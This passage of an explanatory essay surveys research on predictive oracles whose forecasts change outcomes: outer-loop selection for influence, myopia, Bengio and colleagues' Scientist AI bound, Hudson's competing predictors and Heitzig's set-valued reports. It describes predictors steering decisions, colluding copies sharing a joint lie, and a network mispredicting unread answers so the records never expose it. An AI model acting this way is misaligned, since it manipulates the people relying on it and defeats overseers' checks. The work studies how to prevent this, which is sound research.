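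### Gradient steps and selection among models

Whether a model learns to exploit its influence also depends on how developers train it. Most neural networks learn by gradient descent, which makes many small changes to the model to reduce its error on recorded outcomes. Each change treats those outcomes as fixed, so training moves the charity's forecast to 0.6 and stops there.

But suppose the developer trains several copies of the model, publishes each copy's forecasts for a year, and then keeps the copy with the smallest average error. Small differences in training have left one copy forecasting 0.6 and another 0.65. The second has a slightly lower expected error, so with enough appeals the developer keeps it. If the developer makes slightly varied copies of each year's winner, this selection pushes the forecasts towards 1 without any copy planning it. Gradient steps within each year pull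 the forecasts back towards 0.6, so the result depends on how much training the copies get between selections.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike studied this effect in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020). Auto-induced distributional shift happens when a learner changes the data it will later receive. Their basic test resembled a prisoner's dilemma played over time, in which a learner could accept a worse result now to get a better one at the next step. A learner trained only on immediate results should have refused. When they added an outer loop that adjusted the learners according to later performance, some began to accept the worse result. In a simulated recommendation service, strong outer loops improved performance partly by changing the users. They could prevent this by moving learners between copies of the environment, so that a learner seldom benefited from its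 own changes.

These systems were much simpler than a modern language model, but they showed that changing the learning method can bring out a hidden incentive even when the task stays the same. Developers can also add an outer loop unintentionally. For example, a company that keeps whichever version of its forecasting model had the best record last year is selecting for influence as well as accuracy.

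### Goals that reach beyond one question

Rubi and Johannes call an episodic oracle *myopic* and think ordinary training could plausibly produce one. But if the questions in the training data come in a fixed order, no answer can change which question comes next. A model that cared about all its future scores would then behave just like a myopic one, so training wouldn't favour one over the other.

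Suppose an oracle aims to minimise the sum of all its future errors, and its expected error on each appeal is 0.24. If it answers honestly, the charity will ask it about 100 more appeals, which brings the expected total to 24.24. An absurd answer would add at most 1 to the total, and if the charity then stopped using the oracle, there would be no further errors. An oracle that aimed to maximise its total accuracy would have the opposite incentive, and might accept a poor score now to get as many easy questions as possible. A counterfactual oracle could have either goal, and would then distort its prediction of what would happen if nobody read its answer, in order to influence what happens when people do read it.

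One reader thought oracles would obviously be myopic and wondered why Rubi and Johannes discussed the alternatives at such length. The reply was that myopia was more likely than not, but that training doesn't push towards it and nobody could yet test for it reliably. Other readers disagreed about what developers would do to the model afterwards. One warned that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for answers that people rate highly, could make it care about later episodes. Another pointed out that a network trained to imitate people who plan ahead is unlikely to be myopic itself, which is a serious concern for language models because they learn mostly from human writing.

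Myopia may also fail to protect users if the oracle reasons superrationally. A single oracle could treat today's answer as evidence of how it answers on other days, just as each oracle in the earlier deal treated its own choice as evidence about the other's. Suppose distorting today's answer lowers today's score by 0.01, but that score would be 0.05 higher if the oracle's earlier answers had been distorted in the same way. A causal reasoner would ignore the earlier answers because it can't change them. A superrational one might give the distorted answer, even though it cares only about today's score. Historical data can't distinguish these two kinds of reasoner either.

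Rubi and Johannes offer some reassurance about an oracle that is myopic but consequence-aware. A self-fulfilling prediction comes true only if people go along with it, and they usually won't if they can see that it leads somewhere bad for them. Rubi and Johannes admit that this reasoning can fail when each person does best by joining in. In a bank run, for example, once depositors expect a run, each of them is wise to withdraw.

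### Scientist AI and fixed training data

The Scientist AI programme tries to specify a training process that gives a predictor no reason to seek influence. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposes a training objective that doesn't depend on the AI's interactions with the world and has only one best solution. Having a single solution would avoid the ambiguity of the bank-run example, which has three self-confirming answers. The paper argues that more computing power would make such a system safer as well as more accurate, because training would get closer to that solution. This is true only if the solution is safe, and even then training could produce a dangerous system before reaching it.

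Bengio and colleagues address both of these problems in their 2026 paper. They want the predictor to approximate a Bayesian posterior,

P(y | x, D),

which is the probability of a statement y, given a context x and a fixed dataset D, after starting from some broad set of prior beliefs. They call a predictor honest if it approximates this probability without regard to the consequences. An honest predictor can still be wrong if its data are poor.

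To keep the model from picking up human goals by imitation, the developers would rewrite its sources before training. If a fundraiser wrote "the appeal will succeed", the dataset would record that the fundraiser made this claim on a certain date. Only direct measurements, proven statements and the results of computations would count as facts. The predictor would also have to estimate whether the fundraiser's claim was true, since its truth might explain why the fundraiser made it. Bengio and colleagues set out what the rewriting must achieve but don't provide a finished method.

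The central rule is that nothing in training may reward, rank or select a predictor because of the effects of its published answers. This applies to the objective, the updates and the choice between saved versions of the model, so it forbids the yearly selection that favoured exaggeration. Developers may record the effects of published forecasts and include them in the dataset for a later training run, but only as further facts for the predictor to explain.

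The predictor must also treat published answers as interventions, which are actions from outside the system. Suppose the charity tends to publish high forecasts for appeals that already have many pledges. A forecast of 0.9 is then evidence that an appeal has many pledges. If somebody sets the forecast to 0.9 by hand, it will still encourage donors but will provide no evidence about existing pledges. A predictor that makes this distinction can estimate the chance of success separately for each possible announcement, and for publishing nothing.

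A backward-facing oracle that took its own forecast as an input would have had to choose which forecast to give. Here, ordinary program code outside the predictor selects what to publish according to stated criteria, and people can inspect that code. To teach the predictor about interventions, the paper suggests deliberately creating small situations in which forecasts affect outcomes and adding the results to the data. Developers would therefore still need some kind of experiment, as they do with erasures.

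The outside code also checks for harm. Before releasing an answer, it uses the predictor to estimate how much the release would raise the odds of a specified harmful event, compared with withholding the answer. Suppose a bank has a 0.2 chance of a run if the newspaper publishes nothing. Publishing a forecast of 0.9 would raise the odds of a run from 1:4 to 9:1, a 36-fold increase, so the code would withhold it. The code could release a forecast of 0.1, which would make a run less likely. This check assumes that withholding an answer is the cautious option. In the dam example, withholding the answer means that nobody repairs the dam, and the paper acknowledges that such cases need separate treatment.

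### A test for hidden preferences

Bengio and colleagues also try to define mathematically a predictor that has no preference about the future. Roughly, they swap possible futures that are equivalent under the prior beliefs and leave the past unchanged. A *consequence-invariant* predictor gives matching answers before and after the swap. They prove that the Bayesian posterior has this property.

In one example, a marker moves one step left or right along a line. If the predictor publishes a chance between 1/4 and 3/4 of a step to the right, that becomes the true chance. Every forecast in this range is self-confirming, so the predictor could steer the marker without making an inaccurate forecast.

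Suppose the predictor is steering the marker to +5 and publishes 0.7 when the marker is at +2. Swapping left and right turns this into a forecast of 0.3 at −2, so an invariant predictor must publish 0.3 there, which pushes the marker further left. A predictor steering to +5 would publish 0.7 at −2 as well, so it fails the test.

But a predictor can pass the test and still steer towards zero. One that publishes 0.3 at +2 and 0.7 at −2 satisfies the symmetry and keeps pulling the marker back to the middle. The protection therefore depends on how many symmetries the world has and whether they map the harmful outcome to a different one. There may be no symmetry that maps a bank run to an ordinary day of trading.

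Bengio and colleagues require the training process to be invariant. They don't require it of every predictor the process produces, because an imperfect predictor will almost certainly make some lopsided errors. They admit that this requirement would be hard to verify by observing a system's behaviour, and they don't settle exactly how it relates to the simpler rule against rewarding consequences.

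### The bound on dangerous predictors

If training reached its single best solution, the predictor would match the Bayesian posterior on every question, including questions about interventions. Only correct answers about the effects of publishing would then earn a perfect training score, so the three rules in the first table would no longer be equally good. Real training doesn't reach that solution, so Bengio and colleagues ask how likely it is to produce a dangerous predictor along the way.

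They first choose a harmful event and a limit on acceptable risk. A predictor is *dangerous* if using it with the safety check raises the log-odds of that event by more than the limit, compared with a system that never answers. They group all possible predictors into bands with similar training losses. Let R be the largest proportion of dangerous predictors in any band when the network's settings are still random. Let C be the largest factor by which training increases that proportion within a band. The theorem states that, at every step of training,

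P(the predictor is dangerous) ≤ C × R.

For instance, if at most one predictor in a billion is dangerous before training, and training makes dangerous predictors at most 1,000 times as common within any band, the probability is no more than one in a million. This bound holds because the proportion of dangerous predictors in each band after training is at most C × R, and an average over the bands can't be higher than that.

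The only difficulty is showing that C and R are small. Bengio and colleagues expect C to be small because training does not reward predictors for being dangerous. Training might still favour dangerous predictors by accident, if they shared some feature that it rewards for other reasons.

They expect R to be small because they consider only harms that need many coordinated mistakes, or very large ones. In one example, a chatbot seriously damages the mental health of 100 people by sending each of them 100 harmful replies. For this to happen, the predictor that checks the replies must wrongly approve all 10,000. If one predictor in 100 made each mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the proportion of predictors that made all of them would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

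Bengio and colleagues offer this figure only to give a sense of scale, and the theorem doesn't assume that mistakes are independent. Real mistakes often share a cause. If one predictor in 100 had learned that gentle-sounding replies are always safe, it might approve all 10,000 harmful replies for that one reason. The proportion of dangerous predictors would then be one in 100.

An appendix replaces the assumption of independence with a geometric one. It treats a predictor's errors as an arrow in a space with very many dimensions, only a small fraction of which matter for the harm. Suppose there are a million dimensions and 10,000 of them matter. If the arrow points in a random direction, on average about 1% of its squared length will lie in the harmful dimensions. The chance that 2% or more will lie there is below one in 10⁸⁴⁹. But a common cause would make some directions much more likely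 than others, and according to the appendix, the argument can fail if the harmful directions are among the likely ones.

The theorem also gives little protection against a single influential forecast, such as one that starts a bank run, because one forecast may do harm without any coordination. The safety check might detect the danger, but it relies on the same predictor. Small risks can also accumulate. If each of 50 releases raises the odds of a disaster by 10%, together they multiply the odds by about 117, even though each might pass the check. Bengio and colleagues must therefore assume separately that the ideal predictor would be safe over a whole series of answers.

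One objection is that a capable system trained to minimise error will learn to make the world easier to predict. The reply is that outcomes after release never reach the training process, so influencing them can't improve the system's score. This removes the reward for influence within a single training run. A company could still reintroduce that reward over many runs by continuing to use whichever training method had produced the forecasts that turned out best.

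Another objection is that a goal-seeking process might develop inside the network even though nothing rewarded its goal. Bengio and colleagues would require the predictor to support its answers with explicit statements and assign each statement a probability, and training would check these probabilities for consistency. A hidden process would then have to show up in the statements or produce a coordinated pattern of errors, which they argue is rare. They acknowledge that a network could contain beliefs that it can't express in words, so the statements might not reveal everything.

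Critics might also say that a system that only predicts will lose out to AI agents that can search, run experiments and use tools. But outside code can do these things and pass the results to the predictor. If developers instead trained the predictor on the outcomes of its actions, they would restore the incentive that the design is meant to remove. A rule against such training may be the hardest to keep under commercial pressure, because training on outcomes is an effective way to make a system more capable.

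Bengio and colleagues report no experiments. They suggest training many networks from different random starting points and searching for dangerous predictors among those with similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none wouldn't prove it, since neither R nor C can be calculated directly in practice. They would not build the predictor from an existing language model, which has already learned from unlabelled human text. Adapting such a model to their objective could still give some evidence of whether the method makes a model safer or more accurate.

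## Proposals for predictions that stay true once read

Bengio and colleagues hope to train a predictor that gains nothing from its influence. Two other proposals assume that people will read a prediction and react to it. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Rubi Hudson, 2025) makes predictors compete so that none gains when the world becomes easier to predict. Heitzig's oracle reports a set of probabilities that follows from a fixed rule, so it never has to choose between self-confirming answers.

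### Scoring two predictors against each other

A single forward-looking oracle predicts with certainty that the charity's appeal will succeed, because a higher forecast persuades people to donate, which lowers the uncertainty term, q(1 − q), in the oracle's expected error.

Suppose the charity uses two predictors instead. It publishes the first one's forecast, p. The second predictor sees p and gives its own forecast, p₂, in secret. Each predictor's score is the other's squared error minus its own. If the chance of success after publication is q, the first predictor's expected score is

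[q(1 − q) + (p₂ − q)²] − [q(1 − q) + (p − q)²] = (p₂ − q)² − (p − q)².

The uncertainty term cancels because both predictors are forecasting the same appeal. The second predictor does best by answering q, so the first scores −(p − q)². Since q = 0.3 + 0.5p, this equals −0.25(p − 0.6)². The first predictor's best forecast is therefore 0.6, the self-confirming answer, and announcing certain success (p = 1) would lower its score by 0.04.

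Competition removes the reward for exaggeration, but it doesn't determine which self-confirming answer the predictor gives. In the bank-run example, forecasts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 would all score zero, so the predictor has no reason to cause or prevent a run.

### Predictions for several actions

Hudson's main result concerns a decision maker who asks what would happen under each of several possible actions. A forecast changes the outcome through what people do in response, so once the question specifies what they do, the forecast can no longer influence the answer. But the decision maker takes only one action, so nobody can score the predictions for the others.

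Hudson's example is an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. A single predictor that chose its forecast to minimize expected squared error would predict exactly 70%. These patients would then get no extra care and 90% of them would die, but the forecast's expected squared error would be only 0.13. A forecast just above 70% would save most of them, but its expected squared error would be 0.41.

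Asking for two predictions, one with extra care and one without, doesn't help if there is only one predictor. If it honestly predicts a 20% risk with extra care and 90% without, the unit gives the care and the expected error is 0.16. If it falsely predicts a 95% risk with extra care, the unit withholds the care, and the honest prediction of 90% has an expected error of only 0.09. Nobody discovers the lie, because no patient gets the extra care. As Hudson recounts, Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that this problem is general. No scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can guarantee that a decision maker who relies on one predictor and always takes the action that looks best will take the best action.

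One proposal is to reward the predictor for better outcomes. This requires assigning a value to every possible outcome, and any mistake in those values would become part of the predictor's goal. Hudson instead keeps a reward rule that treats all outcomes alike and adds a second predictor.

Each predictor's score is again the difference between the two squared errors, measured on the action the unit takes. If the predictors disagree about an action, the unit uses the more favourable figure. Suppose both predictors know the true risks.

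| First predictor | Second predictor | Extra care? | First's expected score | Second's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Honest | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| Says 95% with care | Honest | Yes | −0.5625 | 0.5625 |
| Says 10% without care | Honest | No | −0.64 | 0.64 |
| Says 95% with care | Says 95% with care | No | 0 | 0 |

A predictor loses if it lies while the other tells the truth. If both make the same false claim, the unit withholds care and neither predictor loses anything, but either could then gain 0.5625 by telling the truth.

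Hudson's theorem covers two or more predictors, where each one's score is reduced by the average score of its rivals. The predictors are in *equilibrium* when none of them can raise its own expected score by changing only its own predictions. In every equilibrium, the decision maker takes the action they would have chosen if they had known the truth. Honesty about every action is always an equilibrium.

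The proof begins with the fact that an honest predictor never has a negative expected score, because no rival's prediction can be closer to the truth. The scores add up to zero, so in equilibrium every predictor's expected score must be zero. If the predictors made a bad action look best, or made the best action look worse than it is, at least one of them could get a positive expected score by telling the truth, so they would not be in equilibrium.

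The theorem assumes that the predictors care only about their own scores and that they all know the true probabilities. The decision maker must also have consistent preferences and stick to the rule about favourable figures. Hudson also proves that no other kind of symmetric scoring rule achieves this for every set of preferences, apart from variations that add a term depending only on the rivals' predictions. Hudson concludes that such incentives for honesty are unlikely to arise by accident, so developers would have to build them in.

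Competition also limits lies about actions that nobody takes. Suppose the unit can choose between treatment A, with a 20% risk of death, and treatment B, with 30%. If one predictor puts B's risk at 60%, its rival can claim that the risk is 19%. The unit then chooses B, and the rival gains 0.3² − 0.11² ≈ 0.08. Any figure for B above 40% lets the rival gain in the same way, so in equilibrium the figures for B stay between 20% and 40%. If the unit needs more accurate figures, it can choose at random among only the treatments it finds acceptable. Hudson proves that, under mild conditions, every treatment with some chance of selection then gets an honest prediction.

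The list of actions may have to be long. If the charity asks only about "a letter" and "a phone call", the forecasts can still influence what the letter says. Suppose it wants to choose among 1,000 possible letters. It can ask what will happen if it picks from the first 500 and what will happen if it picks from the rest, then split the better half in the same way. Repeating this finds the best letter in ten rounds. The forecasts must account for the later choices, but Hudson proves that the predictors still have no incentive to mislead. One round is enough if the charity first asks a separate predictor which letter it will choose, then compares that letter with all the others.

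The problem is more serious when other people read the forecasts too. The founder in Heitzig's example can ask about each of her own plans, but her investors will also react to the answers, and "what happens if I hire two engineers" doesn't specify what the investors do. She could keep the forecasts secret, or she could treat each possible announcement as an action and ask for the chance of success if she publishes a forecast of 0.1, 0.2 and so on. Honest answers would show her how the chance of success depends on the forecast she publishes, and she would choose which one to publish.

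### What the experiments found

Hudson tested the method on small neural networks in an artificial world with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A network with random settings set the probability of each outcome after each action. A simulated decision maker with random preferences favoured the actions with the best predicted results but sometimes took others. Hudson deliberately let training adjust predictions based on how they affected the decision, which is the most direct way to teach a model to manipulate.

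Models trained without a competitor became the most accurate about the action taken, because they steered the decision maker towards predictable actions. Their accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision maker's results stopped improving. Models trained in competition kept improving on both measures. Hudson used two kinds of competitor, which performed about equally well. One was an exact copy of the model, with its predictions held fixed during training. For the other, Hudson switched off random parts of the network to get two slightly different predictions from the same model.

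A second experiment started with models that had already learned to manipulate. Competition with an exact copy reduced the manipulation about as much as training that ignored the effect of predictions on the decision. Competition in which the two predictions differed slightly worked faster and reduced manipulation further. Hudson suggests that the more accurate predictor gains if the decision maker picks an action on which the predictions differ, and that this helps training undo the learned manipulation. The main results also held with more than two predictors, with squared error in place of the logarithmic score, and with a decision maker who averaged the predictions.

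These results fit the theory, but competing against an exact copy worked no better than a stop-gradient, which developers can add to ordinary training without a competitor. For systems like these, the only reason to prefer competition is the gain from slightly different predictions. The method should matter more for a predictor that searches for high-scoring answers while in use, because developers can't block that search by changing the training calculation. Hudson's small networks don't search this way, so only the theorem supports using the method in this more important case.

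### Unequal knowledge and cooperation

Real predictors won't all know the same things. Suppose the predictor that puts treatment B's risk at 60% is mistaken rather than lying. Its rival can still gain by claiming that the risk is 19%, and the unit then chooses B, which kills 30% of patients, over a treatment that kills 20%. The competition that punishes lies thus also rewards a better-informed predictor for steering the decision maker towards options its rival has misjudged. Hudson names equal knowledge as an assumption to relax in future work, and considers it less worrying when both predictions come from the same model.

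Cooperation is a separate danger. Hudson's predictors can't make the kind of deal that could benefit both of Armstrong's counterfactual oracles, because whatever one gains the other loses. But the last row of the table shows that neither loses anything if both lie. If both had some further goal that a false prediction would serve, they could pursue it and still score zero, as long as neither abandoned the joint lie to gain 0.5625.

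Two copies of one model might well keep such a pact. A superrational copy would expect the other to give the same answer it did. Identical answers always score zero against each other, so it would expect zero whether it lied or told the truth, and would have no reason to be accurate. Using copies to equalise knowledge therefore works only if each copy treats the other's answer as fixed, as a causal reasoner does. The experiments with exact copies did this by holding the competitor's predictions fixed during training. Such training would also reward a copy for breaking a pact, so collusion could last only if it were rare enough or well enough hidden to survive the training.

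With more than two predictors, cooperation among them can help the decision maker. Suppose three predictors advise a unit that averages their figures. The true risk of death is 20% with a treatment and 40% without it, but all three predict 100% with it and 40% without it. One predictor can't correct this alone. Even if it predicts 0% with the treatment and 100% without it, the averages are 67% and 60%, and the unit still withholds the treatment. Two predictors together could give the true 20% with the treatment and predict 100% without it. The averages would then be 47% and 80%, so the unit would give the treatment, and the two would each gain 0.32 at the third's expense. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, an earlier preprint of the paper, proves that averaging works for any number of predictors if groups can change their answers together in this way. With only two predictors, it works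 without such groups. The proof requires preferences that obey a standard axiom of expected utility theory.

### Reporting a set of probabilities

If an oracle must give one number and several numbers are self-confirming, someone or something has to choose among them. Heitzig notes that the outside code proposed by Bengio and colleagues may choose the answer with the lower predicted probability of harm. He prefers a rule that involves no judgement about which outcomes are good, so he lets the oracle report a set of probabilities.

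Let f(C) be the probability of the event after the oracle announces the set C. The empty set stands for saying nothing, so f(∅) is the baseline. From any set C, Heitzig forms a new set, F(C), which contains the reaction to every possible announcement made up of numbers in C, including the empty one:

F(C) = {f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C}.

He calls C self-consistent if F(C) = C. After the oracle announces such a set, the true probability is one of the numbers in it. The same is true if it announces only part of the set. The oracle finds its answer as follows:

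1. It starts with the empty set. The reaction to silence is the baseline, so that is the first number in the answer.
2. It works out the reaction to every set it can form from the numbers it has so far, and adds the results.
3. It repeats the second step until nothing new appears. If the numbers go on getting closer to some limit, it includes the limit.

Adding numbers to C can only add numbers to F(C), since every subset of the old C is also a subset of the new one. By the Knaster–Tarski theorem, any rule with this property has a smallest self-consistent set, which is contained in all the others. The oracle reports this set. If readers don't react, it contains only the ordinary forecast.

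The existence proof doesn't need continuity, so it covers the dam, for which no single published risk is correct. The search starts from the baseline of 1 and adds 0, because publishing 1 leads to a repair. Publishing 0 only leads back to 1. The set is now {0, 1}. Whatever the engineers do when they read it, the dam either fails or holds, so the set is complete. The oracle has given a true answer, though "it will certainly fail or certainly hold" is no help to an engineer. (Continuity does matter for step 3. Without it, the search may have to continue beyond the limits.)

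### From the baseline to a self-confirming answer

The full construction can produce sets with gaps, so Heitzig also considers an oracle that may report only intervals. He proves that its answer takes a simple form under two conditions. Readers' reaction to single forecasts must be continuous and never fall as the forecast rises, and their reaction to a range must lie within the span of their reactions to the individual numbers in it. The answer then runs from the baseline to the self-confirming answer that a user would reach by starting at the baseline and asking repeatedly.

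In the charity example, asking the oracle repeatedly moves its answer from 0.4 towards 0.6, so it reports "between 0.4 and 0.6". If donors who read this don't overshoot, their reaction falls between r(0.4) = 0.5 and r(0.6) = 0.6, so the true chance is inside the published range. With a baseline of 0.9, the range would be 0.6 to 0.9. The report therefore still depends on the baseline, unlike a single self-confirming answer.

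The simple formula fails if people react against forecasts. With the pure underdog effect, r(p) = 1 − p, repeated asking never settles on an answer. If the baseline is 0.7 and readers still don't overshoot, the interval construction gives 0.3 to 0.7. This range contains the self-confirming answer of 0.5, but readers learn little more from it than that the race is open.

### The startup example

The startup's baseline is 0.4, and its self-confirming forecasts are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9. For ranges, Heitzig assumes that the founder reacts to the midpoint but that ambiguity unsettles her. If g(m) is the chance of success after a single forecast of m, a range with midpoint m and width w leads to a chance of

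(1 − 0.6w) × g(m) + 0.6w × 0.4.

The wider the range, the closer this comes to the baseline. After a range of 0.10 to 0.90, the chance is about 0.41.

The smallest self-consistent set contains every forecast from 0.10 to about 0.26, plus scattered points up to 0.40. It leaves out 0.8 and 0.9. The unstable forecast of 0.8 separates the forecasts that drift down to 0.1 from those that drift up to 0.9. The baseline is below 0.8, so the search never reaches the high values. The set has gaps because the pull of ambiguity breaks the no-overshoot condition. If the oracle may report only intervals, the construction fills the gaps and gives the whole range from 0.10 to 0.40.

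Heitzig also describes an even-handed variant that starts from the baseline and every self-confirming answer. For the startup, it gives the interval from 0.10 to 0.90. His formula shows how each choice would affect the company.

| Rule for choosing the answer | Report | Resulting chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Single answer with the least risk of failure | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Single answer reached by asking repeatedly | 0.1 | 0.1 |
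| Smallest interval | 0.10 to 0.40 | 0.22 |
| Even-handed set | 0.10 to 0.90 | 0.41 |

Every report in the table is true once the founder has read it. Heitzig's two rules both leave the oracle no choice, and neither refers to what anyone wants, yet the company's chances are nearly twice as high under one as under the other. He calls the decision between them a real modelling choice. The designers make it in advance, where others can inspect it, which is safer than leaving it to a capable system that may have preferences of its own. But a founder may object to the oracle's neutrality if it could have given her an accurate forecast of 0.9 and the high chance of success that comes with it.

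Heitzig rejects another possible rule, which is to report the range from the baseline to the nearest stable answer. If the baseline were 0.6, the nearest stable answer would be 0.9. But a single forecast of 0.6 would lower the chance to about 0.54, which is outside that range, and repeated asking would lead to 0.1.

### Wide answers and missing data

An answer of "between 0.10 and 0.40" is little help to the founder who will resign from her job only if her chance is at least one in three. With Armstrong's perverse donor, who gives a pound less than any prediction, the interval rule would produce "between £0 and £1,000,000". That range does include the original cheque at one end, but the charity still can't plan its year with it. Users can at least see from a wide interval that the outcome depends heavily on what people believe, which they couldn't see from a single number.

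The report can also change abruptly with the baseline. If the startup's investors met the no-overshoot condition, a baseline of 0.79 would give a range of 0.10 to 0.79, and a baseline of 0.81 would give a range of 0.81 to 0.90. An error of two percentage points in the baseline would then turn a warning into a recommendation. The oracle needs real erasures, or a substitute for them, to learn that baseline, as a counterfactual oracle does.

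Learning how people react to other answers is harder still. Even if the oracle reports only whole percentages, it could announce 5,151 different intervals, or about 2.5 × 10³⁰ different sets if it can choose any set. It sees an outcome only for the answer it publishes. Heitzig lists this problem among his open questions. The no-overshoot condition makes the task much smaller because the oracle then needs to learn only how people react to single forecasts. But whether readers meet that condition depends on how they react to ranges.

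Heitzig's design separates a network that predicts reactions from a search that applies the rule. The network is trained only for accuracy, not for its effect on which answer the search finds. This removes the direct reward for steering, but a network that steered for some other reason could still do so by mispredicting reactions to answers that nobody publishes. Suppose it falsely predicts that any single forecast from 0.4 upwards would lift the startup's chance towards 0.9. If the search relies on the no-overshoot condition, it will choose the range 0.40 to 0.90. By Heitzig's formula, the founder's chance after she reads that range is about 0.55, compared with 0.22 after the correct report. Because 0.55 falls within the published range, the records contain no evidence that the network's predictions were false.

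This is the same problem as in the intensive care unit, with announcements in place of treatments. A competing predictor might expose the false claims, but nobody has shown that the two proposals work together. Hudson's theorem assumes a decision maker who picks the most attractive prediction, and Heitzig's search follows a different rule. The designers could test the claims directly by occasionally publishing other answers at random, but some founders would then receive an answer that the rule had not selected and that might not be true once they had read it.
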